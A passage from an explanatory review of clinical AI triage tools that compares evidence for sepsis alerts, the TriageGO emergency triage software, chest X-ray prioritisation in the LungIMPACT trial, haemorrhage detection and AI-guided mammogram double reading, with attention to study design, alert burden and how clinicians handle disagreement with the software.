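The device flagged 185 of 233 visits with sepsis, or 79.4%, and did not flag 6,715 of 7,499 visits without it, or 89.5%. The company had aimed to show that the whole confidence interval for each rate was above 80%. The second rate met that goal, but the first did not, because its interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA still cleared the device, based on its overall performance, as substantially equivalent to a sepsis product already on the market. That product is for patients whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood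 culture, whereas Bayesian Health's device monitors all adult patients.

The alert burden in the test depends on whether one counts visits or flags. Of the 969 visits with at least one flag, 185 (19%) were true detections. The device produced 1,895 flags in all, and only 221 of them (11.7%) fell near the onset of sepsis in a patient who had it, so clinicians would see seven or eight false flags for each true one.

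Company officials told CIDRAP that the platform is the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinical suspicion. The 79.4% doesn't establish that, because a flag could count as a true detection whether it came before onset or up to 24 hours after, when it would be of little use if the patient were already on antibiotics.

### Different definitions of sepsis

Comparing the two systems' results directly may not show which is better. In the rows below, each hospital visit or stay is counted once.

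| System | How evaluators identified sepsis | Visits with sepsis | Cases flagged | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version, Michigan | Public health surveillance criteria, or diagnosis codes with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction | 6.6% | 33% | 12% |
| Epic, second version, four systems | Sepsis-3 criteria | 1.8% to 6.4% | 60%, by design | 13% to 26% |
| TREWS, five hospitals | Computer criteria that allow for other illnesses | 2.1% | 82% | 25% |
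| Bayesian Health device, four hospitals | Review by doctors, after computer screening | 3.0% | 79% | 19% |

Dutta and colleagues show how much the definition of sepsis alone can change a model's measured performance. They judged one set of scores from the second version of Epic's model, covering 198,494 hospital visits, by three common definitions. Sepsis-3 is the usual choice in research, and their hospitals had trained the model on it. SEP-1 is used to report the quality of US hospitals, and the Adult Sepsis Event is used for public health surveillance.

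| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |

The model looks excellent under SEP-1 but only good under the Adult Sepsis Event, even though the software and patients are the same. SEP-1 gives the best discrimination but also has the fewest cases, and a smaller share of alerts was correct under it than under Sepsis-3. The time of onset also differs by hours between definitions, which changes how much warning a model seems to give.

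The evaluators also counted different alerts. The Michigan team excluded Epic scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, whereas the 82% for TREWS includes flagged patients who were already being treated. Of the 8,033 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged, only 3,775 met the researchers' conditions for studying its effect on treatment, chiefly that no doctor had ordered antibiotics before the alert and that the patient received some within a day after it. That is 39% of all sepsis cases, well below 82%, but it isn't directly comparable with Epic's 33% sensitivity because some patients were excluded for reasons other than earlier treatment. A fair comparison would run both systems silently on the same patients, apply one definition of sepsis, and count only the alerts that came before a doctor acted.

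## Advice to triage nurses in the emergency department

TREWS and the Epic model follow patients for hours or days, and each new test result can change the score. A triage nurse has only a few minutes with someone who has just arrived, and must assign an urgency level from what the patient says, how they look and one set of vital signs. That level largely determines how long the patient waits and where they go next.

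### How nurses assign an urgency level

More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*). It runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. Training slides from Texas Tech University's health sciences centre break the decision into four questions. The first two identify patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention (level 1) and patients who should not wait (level 2). *Emergency Severity Index Stratified by Post-Triage Lactate* lists sudden confusion, severe pain and a high risk of deterioration as grounds for level 2.

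For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the patient will need. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Blood tests, X-rays, CT scans and intravenous fluids each count once, while tablets and crutches don't count. Someone with a twisted ankle who needs only an X-ray is level 4, and someone with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a scan is level 3, even if both will probably go home. The nurse then considers moving a level 3 patient up to level 2 if any vital sign is in a danger zone.

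Many European hospitals use the Manchester Triage System, which also has five levels. Patients at the least urgent level should wait no more than four hours, according to *Risk of mortality and cardiopulmonary arrest in critical patients*.

Triage is quick. *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors* reports an average of 1.4 minutes per patient, cites averages of 2.6 to 5.9 minutes from other studies, and recommends two to five. Nurses are also often interrupted. In *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department*, Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018) observed 118 triage interviews and found that 57% were interrupted, most often by other nurses. Interruptions took up 17% of the time in those interviews. A nurse in this position has time to read a sentence or two of advice from a computer, but not much more.

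### What a wrong level costs

Undertriage means assigning a patient too low an urgency level, and overtriage means assigning too high a level. Sax and colleagues estimated the rate of each from 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California. They wrote rules to determine the correct level from what happened later in the visit. For example, a level 3 patient who went on to need a critical intervention counts as undertriaged, and one who used fewer than two resources counts as overtriaged.

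By these rules, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%. They put 61% of patients in level 3, which does little to rank those waiting. The index's sensitivity for critical illness was only 66%.

The rules classify each case using what happened after triage, so these rates overstate how many mistakes nurses could have avoided. For example, a patient with chest pain who is assigned level 2 and then needs only an electrocardiogram (ECG) counts as overtriaged, though a careful nurse might assign level 2 again. Some of the undertriage looks more avoidable. Among the level 3 patients who needed certain urgent medicines, about half received concentrated dextrose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of the patients given dextrose had pharmacy records showing that they took insulin or a similar diabetes drug that can cause low blood sugar.

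*Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that Black patients had 20% greater odds of mistriage than white patients.

In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 people with one of three emergencies to find out how undertriage affects patients. The table gives the adjusted times, in minutes from arrival, for aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery) and subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain), two of the three emergencies.

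| | Correctly triaged | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection: CT scan ordered | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| Aortic dissection: beta-blocker ordered | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| Aortic dissection: left the department | 295 | 359 |
| Brain haemorrhage: CT scan ordered | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Brain haemorrhage: blood pressure drug ordered | 85.0 | 118.3 |
| Brain haemorrhage: left the department | 142.6 | 150.3 |

The extra 64 minutes for aortic dissection is the most worrying figure, since Sax and colleagues cite estimates that 0.5% to 2% of patients with one form of it die each hour after symptoms begin. Triage may not account for all of the extra time, because patients with vague symptoms are harder both to triage and to diagnose, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

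The third emergency was a type of heart attack, for which assigning the wrong triage level changed the time to testing by less than a minute. All 21 departments have a protocol under which triage nurses get a rapid ECG for anyone who might be having a heart attack, and the median time to the ECG order was under five minutes at every triage level. When a condition has a quick and cheap test, a fixed rule can protect patients from a triage error without any prediction.

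Overtriage mostly harms other patients, because staff spend time on someone who could have waited.

### How TriageGO suggests a level

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TriageGO to help nurses with this decision. One of them, Scott Levin, co-founded a company around it in 2017. The diagnostics firm Beckman Coulter then bought the company, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022). By late 2022, three Johns Hopkins emergency departments were using the software, as were hospitals in Florida and Connecticut.

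Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works. The inputs are the patient's age and sex, how they arrived, their main complaint, their active medical problems and five vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure. From these, a model fitted to each hospital's own data estimates the probability of three outcomes:

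- critical care, meaning intensive care or death in hospital
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department
- admission to hospital.

The model is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees.

The software then turns the probabilities into a level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, it suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise the probability of admission determines whether it suggests 3, 4 or 5. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a hospital sets the threshold for surgery at 5%. A man with stomach pain and a 7% risk of surgery would get a 2. If his risks of surgery and critical care were both 1%, a 40% chance of admission might give him a 3, and a 5% chance might give him a 4.

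Because of these thresholds, calibration matters as well as ranking. The suggested level does not show how close the risk was to a threshold, because a 5.1% risk and a 50% risk of surgery could both appear as a 2.

The ESI defines levels 3 to 5 by the resources a patient is expected to need, while the TriageGO software uses the chance of admission. A patient who needs blood tests and a scan but will almost certainly go home is a 3 under the ESI but could well be a 4 under TriageGO. Where nurses follow the software's advice, some patients will therefore likely move out of level 3, even if the nurses were already applying the ESI correctly.

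The nurse sees the suggested level within seconds, along with reasons for it in ordinary language. The software generates these reasons from Shapley values, which split the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average risk into a contribution from each input. A fast heart rate might contribute four percentage points and age two. The nurse has just measured the heart rate, so it is easy to check. But the reasons can cover only the model's inputs, and the published list doesn't include a grey face or how much pain the patient is in. The nurse, who can see the patient, makes the final decision.

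### Before and after at three departments

The main study of TriageGO in use is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, which Andrew Taylor and colleagues at Yale and Johns Hopkins published in NEJM AI in February 2025. They compared the 180 days before TriageGO was introduced with the 180 days after at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system, which started using it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The figures below come from Levin and colleagues, who reused the data, except for the shares for levels 1 and 2, which were calculated by subtraction.

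| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The biggest change was the rise in patients classified as low-urgency, whom hospitals can often treat in a fast-track area without a bed. The developers wanted this change. Levin told Johns Hopkins Medicine that the tool helps nurses identify more low-risk patients with confidence.

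The study suggests that nurses got better at recognizing the very ill, even though they moved so many people down. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length, reports that nurses identified more of the patients who later needed intensive care or died in hospital. Patients also reached their first care area sooner, and high-urgency patients waited over two hours less for transfer to critical care. The median stay for all patients fell by only 19 minutes, of which Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 to the tool after adjustment.

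A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this the software caused. The two 180-day periods fall in different halves of the year, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends may have affected the results. For a department that started in May 2021, the "before" period included a winter of Covid-19 and the "after" period was mostly summer and autumn. The use of three different start dates helps a little, because one outside event is less likely to explain similar changes after each. But a new system also brings training and attention to triage, which might have improved triage even without the software's predictions.

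The rise in visits is another reason for caution. Levin and colleagues argue that shorter stays made room for 9.6% more patients. But if the total hours of care are unchanged, as their model of a full department assumes, stays that are 5% shorter make room for only about 5% more. The rest of the rise probably has another cause, perhaps patients returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased.

The study also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department to see whether better triage improved their health. This matters most for the additional patients in levels 4 and 5. If one of them went home too soon and deteriorated two days later, the figures for waiting times and length of stay would not reflect it.

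Hospitals have a financial reason to want faster triage. Revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million between the two periods. Levin and colleagues estimate that this improved the operating margin by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Johns Hopkins, Levin and another developer receive royalties from TriageGO. Beckman Coulter's parent company funded the economic analysis, and Taylor reports research funding from Beckman Coulter.

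### Agreement with the advice

TriageGO asks nurses whether they agree with its suggestion before they assign a triage level. Taylor and colleagues found that nurses with high agreement rates generally did better than the software alone, while nurses with lower rates did worse than the software on every measure.

Nurses who did better than the software must have chosen their disagreements well, and those who did worse must have overridden more good advice than bad. The researchers point out that the nurses who did better may simply have been better nurses, who could tell when the software was right. The results therefore don't show that nurses should agree with it more often. Telling nurses to follow every suggestion might help those who did worse than the software, but it would prevent the corrections that put the others ahead.

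Agreement is also a weak measure of reliance here, because nurses see the suggestion before they record a level of their own.

A study at six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai health system in New York recorded nurses' own predictions, but only of whether a patient would be admitted. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises the results for 46,912 visits. Nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine learning model 85.4%, and combining the two did not help. Needing admission is different from needing urgent care, since a frail patient may be certain to need a bed but able to wait an hour for it.

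Evidence that models rank patients well is much stronger than evidence that they help. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies. The four that could be pooled predicted critical care or deterioration in adults, with an average AUROC of 0.87. Few studies reported calibration or performance at the thresholds a department would use. The review's hypothetical projection is that AI could prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits while adding 45 to 120 false alarms. Three or four false alarms for each critically ill patient found would be worthwhile in most departments, but nobody has observed this ratio.

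### A decision tree that doctors can read

TriageGO's reasons are a summary that software writes after a complex model has made its prediction. Another approach is to use a model simple enough to show in full. *An explainable multi-agent system for syncope diagnosis and prognosis in the emergency department* (Furlan et al., 2026) takes this approach to syncope, or fainting. Most people who faint are in no danger, but those who faint because of a heart problem need treatment quickly.

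The researchers enrolled 266 patients with a median age of 73 at three hospitals. Two experienced investigators read the emergency reports and decided whether each patient's syncope had a cardiovascular cause. Large language models processed the unstructured text of the records and augmented the training data, but a decision tree makes the classification. A doctor can follow a patient's path through the tree's questions and see which answer led to "cardiovascular". A second tree predicts adverse events in the next 30 days.

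The path through the tree is a faithful explanation, because the software followed it to reach its answer. But the path doesn't show how the tree's inputs were produced. If a language model misreads a note and records that a patient has no history of heart disease, the tree will apply its rules correctly to a false fact. The doctor would have to check the inputs against the patient's record as well as read the path.

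Accuracy was modest. Furlan and colleagues report a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.57 for the cause and 0.43 for 30-day events. This measure uses all four counts of right and wrong answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN are the false positives and false negatives. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have a cardiovascular cause. A decision tree that identified 23 of them and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 70 would score 0.57, and few doctors would send a patient home based on its prediction alone.

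These results don't show that readable models have to be less accurate, since TriageGO predicts different outcomes from far more data. The physicians in the syncope study could use the tree to judge the quality of its predictions, which is valuable when about one in five might be wrong, as in the example. But a triage nurse with two minutes probably doesn't have time to check a path through the tree, though a doctor investigating a faint may.

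### British demands and missing evidence

Gull argues in *Clinical AI tools need to prioritise confidence, not speed*, published in the British trade publication Health Service Journal, that AI triage will improve emergency care only when clinicians can "trust, understand, and confidently act on" its recommendations. The evidence supports some of these conditions better than others. Advice that nobody acts on can't help patients, but the clinicians who used TREWS acted on its alerts without fully understanding how it worked. Confidence is useful only if the advice deserves it, and the Yale nurses who did best sometimes rejected the advice they were given.

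British evidence on whether to trust such advice is thin, especially outside hospitals. Patients in England now often describe their symptoms on an online form before seeing anyone. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, report that monthly online requests to general practices rose from 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million two years later, though not all of these go through AI. In a review they examined, 19 of the 22 studies of AI triage used data from real patients in emergency departments or hospitals. The other three, on primary care, relied on invented cases or interviews.

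Results from emergency departments may not apply to online forms. TriageGO uses five vital signs that a nurse has just measured, whereas an online form collects only what the patient thinks to type. Alamoudi and colleagues also found little evidence on delayed diagnoses or other harm, or on whether accuracy differs by age, ethnicity, language or deprivation. They want systems to show a short list of the main reasons for urgency and how uncertain the system is, and to give consistent reasons for near-identical patients. TriageGO's display, as Levin and colleagues describe it, shows reasons but no measure of uncertainty.

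An evaluation by RAND Europe and the University of Oxford should fill some of these gaps. RAND's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* states that parts of the health service already use AI for triage, but that little is known about how they use it, what works and for whom. The researchers plan to find out which products are in use, how well they work, how services monitor them and whether they widen inequalities. They also intend to advise on what evidence should lead a service to adopt or stop using a system, and they are considering future links to the NHS App and the 111 advice service. British emergency departments will need a separate study because this one focuses on patients' first contact with the NHS, mainly through general practice.

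## AI that moves suspicious chest X-rays up the reading queue

A triage nurse sees the patient in person, but when a GP in England sends someone for a chest X-ray, the image waits in a queue and the patient has usually gone home before anyone interprets it. The reader may be a radiologist or a reporting radiographer, who is trained to interpret X-rays as well as take them.

A chest X-ray is often the first test for lung cancer. If it looks suspicious, England's national lung cancer pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. But in April 2025 the median wait was two days for the X-ray report and 15 days for a chest CT. Software can check an X-ray within minutes, so it could move suspicious ones to the front of the reading queue.

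### The LungIMPACT trial

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. The study analysed 93,326 adult X-rays, all requested by primary care. The software, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, looks for 29 types of abnormality and returns a copy of the image with suspicious areas marked and the findings named.

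The researchers randomised weekdays at each hospital rather than patients. On prioritisation days, qXR sent a notification to the worklist for every X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that someone could report it immediately. On the other days, staff reported X-rays in the usual order. The notification could be as simple as a worklist column showing yes or no, according to a systems designer at one of the trial's hospitals whom Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues interviewed for *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (2026).

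The trial compared days with AI prioritisation to days without it, but readers could see the software's marks on both. It therefore can't show whether reading with AI is better than reading without it. On any day, the radiographer who took the X-ray could also flag it for attention.

According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), the team hoped that patients on prioritisation days might wait while staff checked the result and then have a CT scan the same day "if possible".

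### Thirteen hours out of 46 days

The times below are medians, counted from the X-ray.

| | No prioritisation | Prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| CT scan, all later scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if staff coded the X-ray as needing one | 7 days | 6 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |
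| Number of CT scans on the same day | 84 | 88 |
| Number of CT scans within 72 hours | 236 | 241 |

Only the reporting time differed significantly. (The wait for a CT scan looks longer than the wait for a diagnosis because the first figure includes every later scan, many of which had nothing to do with the X-ray.)

Prioritisation brought reports forward by 12.9 hours, about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis. Instant reports for everyone would have saved only about 4%. These percentages are rough, because the reporting times cover all patients and only 558 had lung cancer. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-day reduction, about five times what instant reporting could save by itself. To achieve that, prioritisation also had to trigger other steps, above all a CT scan before the patient went home. With a median report time of 34 hours, that seldom happened. Only 172 patients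 had a same-day scan, and they were split almost evenly between the two arms.

The result for diagnosis is less precise than the headline suggests, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% faster to 16% slower, or about a week either way. Prioritisation could have had a modest benefit, but it is hard to see how when the number of scans within 72 hours hardly differed. However, 3.4% of patients had a CT scan within two weeks on prioritisation days, against 3.0% on other days. The researchers compared how long these patients waited, which was eight days in both arms, but did not compare how many there were. Prioritisation may have prompted a few extra scans without bringing diagnoses forward.

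Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals installing such software for X-rays from primary care should leave worklist prioritisation out.

### When reordering a queue helps

Moving one X-ray forward moves others back, which may have exaggerated the 13-hour gap between the arms. An X-ray taken on a Monday without prioritisation was often still waiting on Tuesday, and if Tuesday was a prioritisation day, newly flagged images could overtake it. Part of the gap could therefore be delay added to X-rays from days without prioritisation rather than time saved for those from prioritisation days.

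Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, worked out the effect with queueing theory. They work at the FDA, which has a separate device class for triage software. In their simplest model, scans arrive at random and one radiologist reads them. Without AI, the average wait is:

average wait = reading time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the time that the radiologist is busy. Suppose that each scan takes 10 minutes to read and 10% of patients have the disease. The software catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 11% of the others, and the radiologist breaks off from any other scan to read a flagged one. The standard formulas for such a queue then give these average waits, in minutes:

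| | Radiologist busy 30% of the time | Radiologist busy 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All scans, in order of arrival | 4.3 | 40 |
| With AI: flagged scans | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| With AI: other scans | 5.2 | 49 |
| With AI: patients with the disease | 0.8 | 4.2 |

Patients with the disease save about 3 minutes in the quiet clinic and 36 minutes in the busy one. Thompson and colleagues put the savings at about 2 minutes and about an hour, so these figures are approximate, but by both estimates the software helps far more where the queue is long. They also found a smaller saving with two radiologists than with one.

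The average wait across all patients stays at 40 minutes in the busy clinic, because the radiologist does the same work in a different order. Unflagged scans, including those of the 5% of diseased patients whom the software misses, now wait longer, at 49 minutes. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to several diseases and several AI products. It found that prioritisation can substantially delay patients who have an urgent condition that none of the products is designed to detect.

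Reordering also works only if the flag is selective. In LungIMPACT, qXR marked an opacity (a pale patch on the lung) on at least 19,215 X-rays, about a fifth of the total. It classified the X-ray as abnormal in 503 of the 558 patients with cancer. If every opacity triggered a notification, no more than about one flagged X-ray in 38 came from a patient with lung cancer, and the priority queue was long. *Prevalence of AI findings on Chest X-ray in patients with lung cancer* describes one remedy, which is to identify the AI findings associated with lung cancer and use them to decide what gets priority.

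Even a well-chosen flag saves only the time that the X-ray would have spent in the queue. This helps only if that time matters to the patient and someone is ready to act when the report arrives. LungIMPACT had a long queue, but two days is a small part of a 46-day pathway, and patients then had to wait for a CT scan. A radiologist told Stavropoulou and colleagues that each same-day CT slot they found for a patient delayed somebody else. At another of the hospitals, patients with abnormal X-rays could already have a CT scan the same day, so staff there expected little from the software.

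### The radiographers who halved the wait

An earlier trial called radioX, which did not involve AI, had given the LungIMPACT team good reason to hope for more. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) reports on 8,682 patients whom GPs had sent to Homerton University Hospital in London. The researchers randomised half-day sessions so that a radiographer reported each X-ray either before the patient left or within 24 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without.

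Time to diagnosis differed by 31 days between the arms, which faster reading can't explain. The median report took less than an hour in one arm and about an hour in the other, a far smaller difference than in LungIMPACT. The arms also differed in what happened after a suspicious X-ray. In the immediate arm, the patient was still in the building, the radiographer could request a CT scan without going through a doctor, and the hospital offered that scan the same day. Fifteen of the trial's 49 patients with lung cancer had a same-day scan.

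The true effect may well be less than a halving, since the estimate rests on only 49 cancers at one hospital, with a p-value of 0.03. The researchers also replaced their planned main outcome, time to treatment, with time to diagnosis, because the date of diagnosis was easier to define. A neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting had the same 63-day median as the slower arm, which is reassuring, but it had only 11 cancers.

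The LungIMPACT researchers considered requiring a human to review every flagged X-ray before the patient left, but decided against it because they would then have been testing a new pathway rather than the AI. The trial therefore gave a clear answer about the AI alone, but nobody yet knows what qXR could do in a hospital organised like Homerton in 2017. Nick Woznitza, who led both trials, said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London trust that ran LungIMPACT: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." The team now suggests that an AI flag should prompt an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a prearranged set of further tests.

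Researchers in Glasgow have also evaluated software from the same company, on 87,000 chest X-rays in nine hospitals. Most of their papers were still being written when the University of Glasgow published *The RADICAL Study*.

### Brain haemorrhage, where minutes count

Bleeding inside the skull should suit prioritisation much better. According to *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, 40% of patients die within a month, and the bleed grows most in the first 6 to 24 hours. A radiologist needs less than 15 minutes to read the CT scan, but outside normal hours the scan may wait about four hours. The patient is usually in an emergency department, where doctors can reverse blood thinners or call a neurosurgeon as soon as they know about the bleed.

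*Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026) compares two months at a network of radiologists who read emergency scans remotely. The network had no AI in June 2020 (283 patients) but had it in June 2021 (289 patients). The software caught 97.3% of haemorrhages and correctly cleared 96.0% of the other scans. The mean time to a report fell by 26.6 minutes. For patients with a haemorrhage, radiologists began their assessment 31 minutes sooner on average, but with only about 70 such patients, the difference was not statistically significant.

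The fall for all patients is the clearer result, but also the more surprising one. Under the queueing model, a new reading order should leave the overall average roughly unchanged, so something else probably changed too. Radiologists may have read faster because they could see the AI's answer, or the network may have had more staff or fewer scans in the second June. Three of the seven authors work for Avicenna.AI, an AI company.

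A larger prospective study found no gain. Cody Savage and colleagues followed 9,954 head CT scans, about a fifth of which showed a haemorrhage. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports that those positive scans took an average of 147.1 minutes to report without AI and 149.9 minutes with it. AI triage therefore doesn't always save time, even when the condition is urgent. Software has little to reorder if staff already read the most likely emergencies first, and the largest gains probably come where they don't. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19.

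### When the software and the reader disagree

LungIMPACT also recorded an unusually large number of disagreements between the software and the final report, which differed on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). A difference on any finding counted, so in many of these cases both could have classified the X-ray as abnormal.

Experienced readers reviewed 26,505 of the disagreements. They found nothing that needed action in 21,511 and something that did in 4,994, or 19%. Most of the latter were incidental findings for the GP to follow up, but 672 were suspected lung cancers. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750 actionable cases, apparently because it includes the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.)

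The software's errors were usually false marks. Among the X-rays with a disagreement, reviewers upheld only 1,306 of its 7,089 nodule marks, or 18%. Readers told the researchers that they dismissed most false marks quickly, which is sensible when four in five are wrong. But 2.6% of the X-rays with a rejected nodule mark came from patients who were later diagnosed with lung cancer, compared with 0.7% of those where neither the software nor the reviewers found a nodule. In some cases the software may have marked a real tumour but mislabelled it.

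The researchers then divided the 558 patients with lung cancer by what the report and the software had concluded.

| Report | Software | Patients | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

For the 53 patients in the third row, the reader had the software's marks available but still reported a normal X-ray. Their diagnosis came a median of 68 days later than when the reader and the software agreed that something was wrong. Some of these cases look like detrimental overrides, in which a clinician rejects correct advice, but it isn't certain how many. "Abnormal" covers any finding, so the software may have marked an enlarged heart and missed the tumour. Faint tumours also take longer to diagnose, whoever reads the X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only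 a few cases in which the reader had definitely made a mistake, and they had not planned this analysis in advance.

LungIMPACT did not test any way of handling such disagreements, so what would have helped these 53 patients is a matter of inference.

The readers had some explanation, because the software had marked an area and named a finding. If it marked the tumour, the reader needed a reason to take this mark more seriously than the many false ones. A calibrated probability of cancer or a comparison with the patient's earlier X-rays might have provided that reason. One radiologist complained to Stavropoulou and colleagues that the tool could only indicate that "there's a blob there", whereas a reader also considers the patient's age and clinical history. If the software marked something other than the tumour, a clearer explanation would only have helped the reader dismiss the mark, and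 the cancer would still have gone unreported.

An escalation rule could work in both situations, because a second person would look at the whole X-ray. Sending every disagreement to a second reader would require many extra readings, about 530 for each of the 53 patients. Limiting the rule to nodule marks that the report doesn't mention would cut the extra readings by at least three-quarters, but would miss any cancers that the software had labelled as something else. A hospital could also ask the first reader to record why they rejected a mark ("old scar, unchanged since 2021") and send the X-ray on only if they gave no such reason or the patient was at high risk. Woznitza and colleagues also suggest combining the AI's findings with the patient's baseline risk. Trials in breast screening have already used an AI score to decide how many people read a mammogram.

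Such a rule could backfire. Stavropoulou and colleagues found that radiographers tended to accept the software's flags even when they suspected a false alarm, because they were accountable for the report. Having to justify each rejection in writing might strengthen that tendency and send more healthy people for CT scans, which were already the bottleneck. The rule would also need retesting for each product. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes a comparison in which commercial systems often flagged different patients.

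Rules based on disagreement between the reader and the software would not have reached the 33 patients whose X-rays looked normal to both, and who waited longest. According to UCLH, X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers. These patients could have been diagnosed earlier only if a doctor had been worried enough by their symptoms to order a CT scan despite the normal X-ray.

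## A risk score that decides how many radiologists read a mammogram

In LungIMPACT, AI changed when someone read an X-ray. Researchers in breast screening have used it to change how many people read one.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because one may see a cancer that the other misses. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the second radiologist reads about 2,300 mammograms for each extra cancer found, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

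Double reading works differently from place to place. In southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see what the first one decided. In Germany, the two read independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference. In both countries, women whose mammograms still look suspicious are recalled for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy.

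Nearly all women who attend screening are healthy, so most second readings change nothing. If software could pick out the mammograms most likely to show cancer, a programme could keep the second reading for those.

### The reading rule in MASAI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this idea at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

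The risk score works as an escalation rule, because a score of 10 brings in another radiologist. The AI never cleared a woman by itself. The researchers set the threshold in advance, whereas the CoDoC system learned from data when to defer on mammograms.

The score also determined what help the radiologists got.

| Score | Radiologists | Marks on the image | Special instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
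| 1 to 7 | One | No | None |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes | None |
| 10 | Two | Yes | None |
| 10H, roughly the top 1% | Two | Yes | Recall unless obviously a false alarm |

Each mark circled a suspicious area and gave it its own score from 1 to 98. The software hid the marks at first, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on only after reading the images unaided. In one example from the trial, a mark scored 84 circled a cancer five millimetres across. The marks are only limited explanations, because they show where the software found something suspicious but not why.

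Radiologists could, by contrast, see the examination's overall score from the start, both in the worklist and beside the images. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence them. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew a mammogram was high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. Other screening designs hide AI output to prevent automation bias, whereas this one tried to benefit from it.

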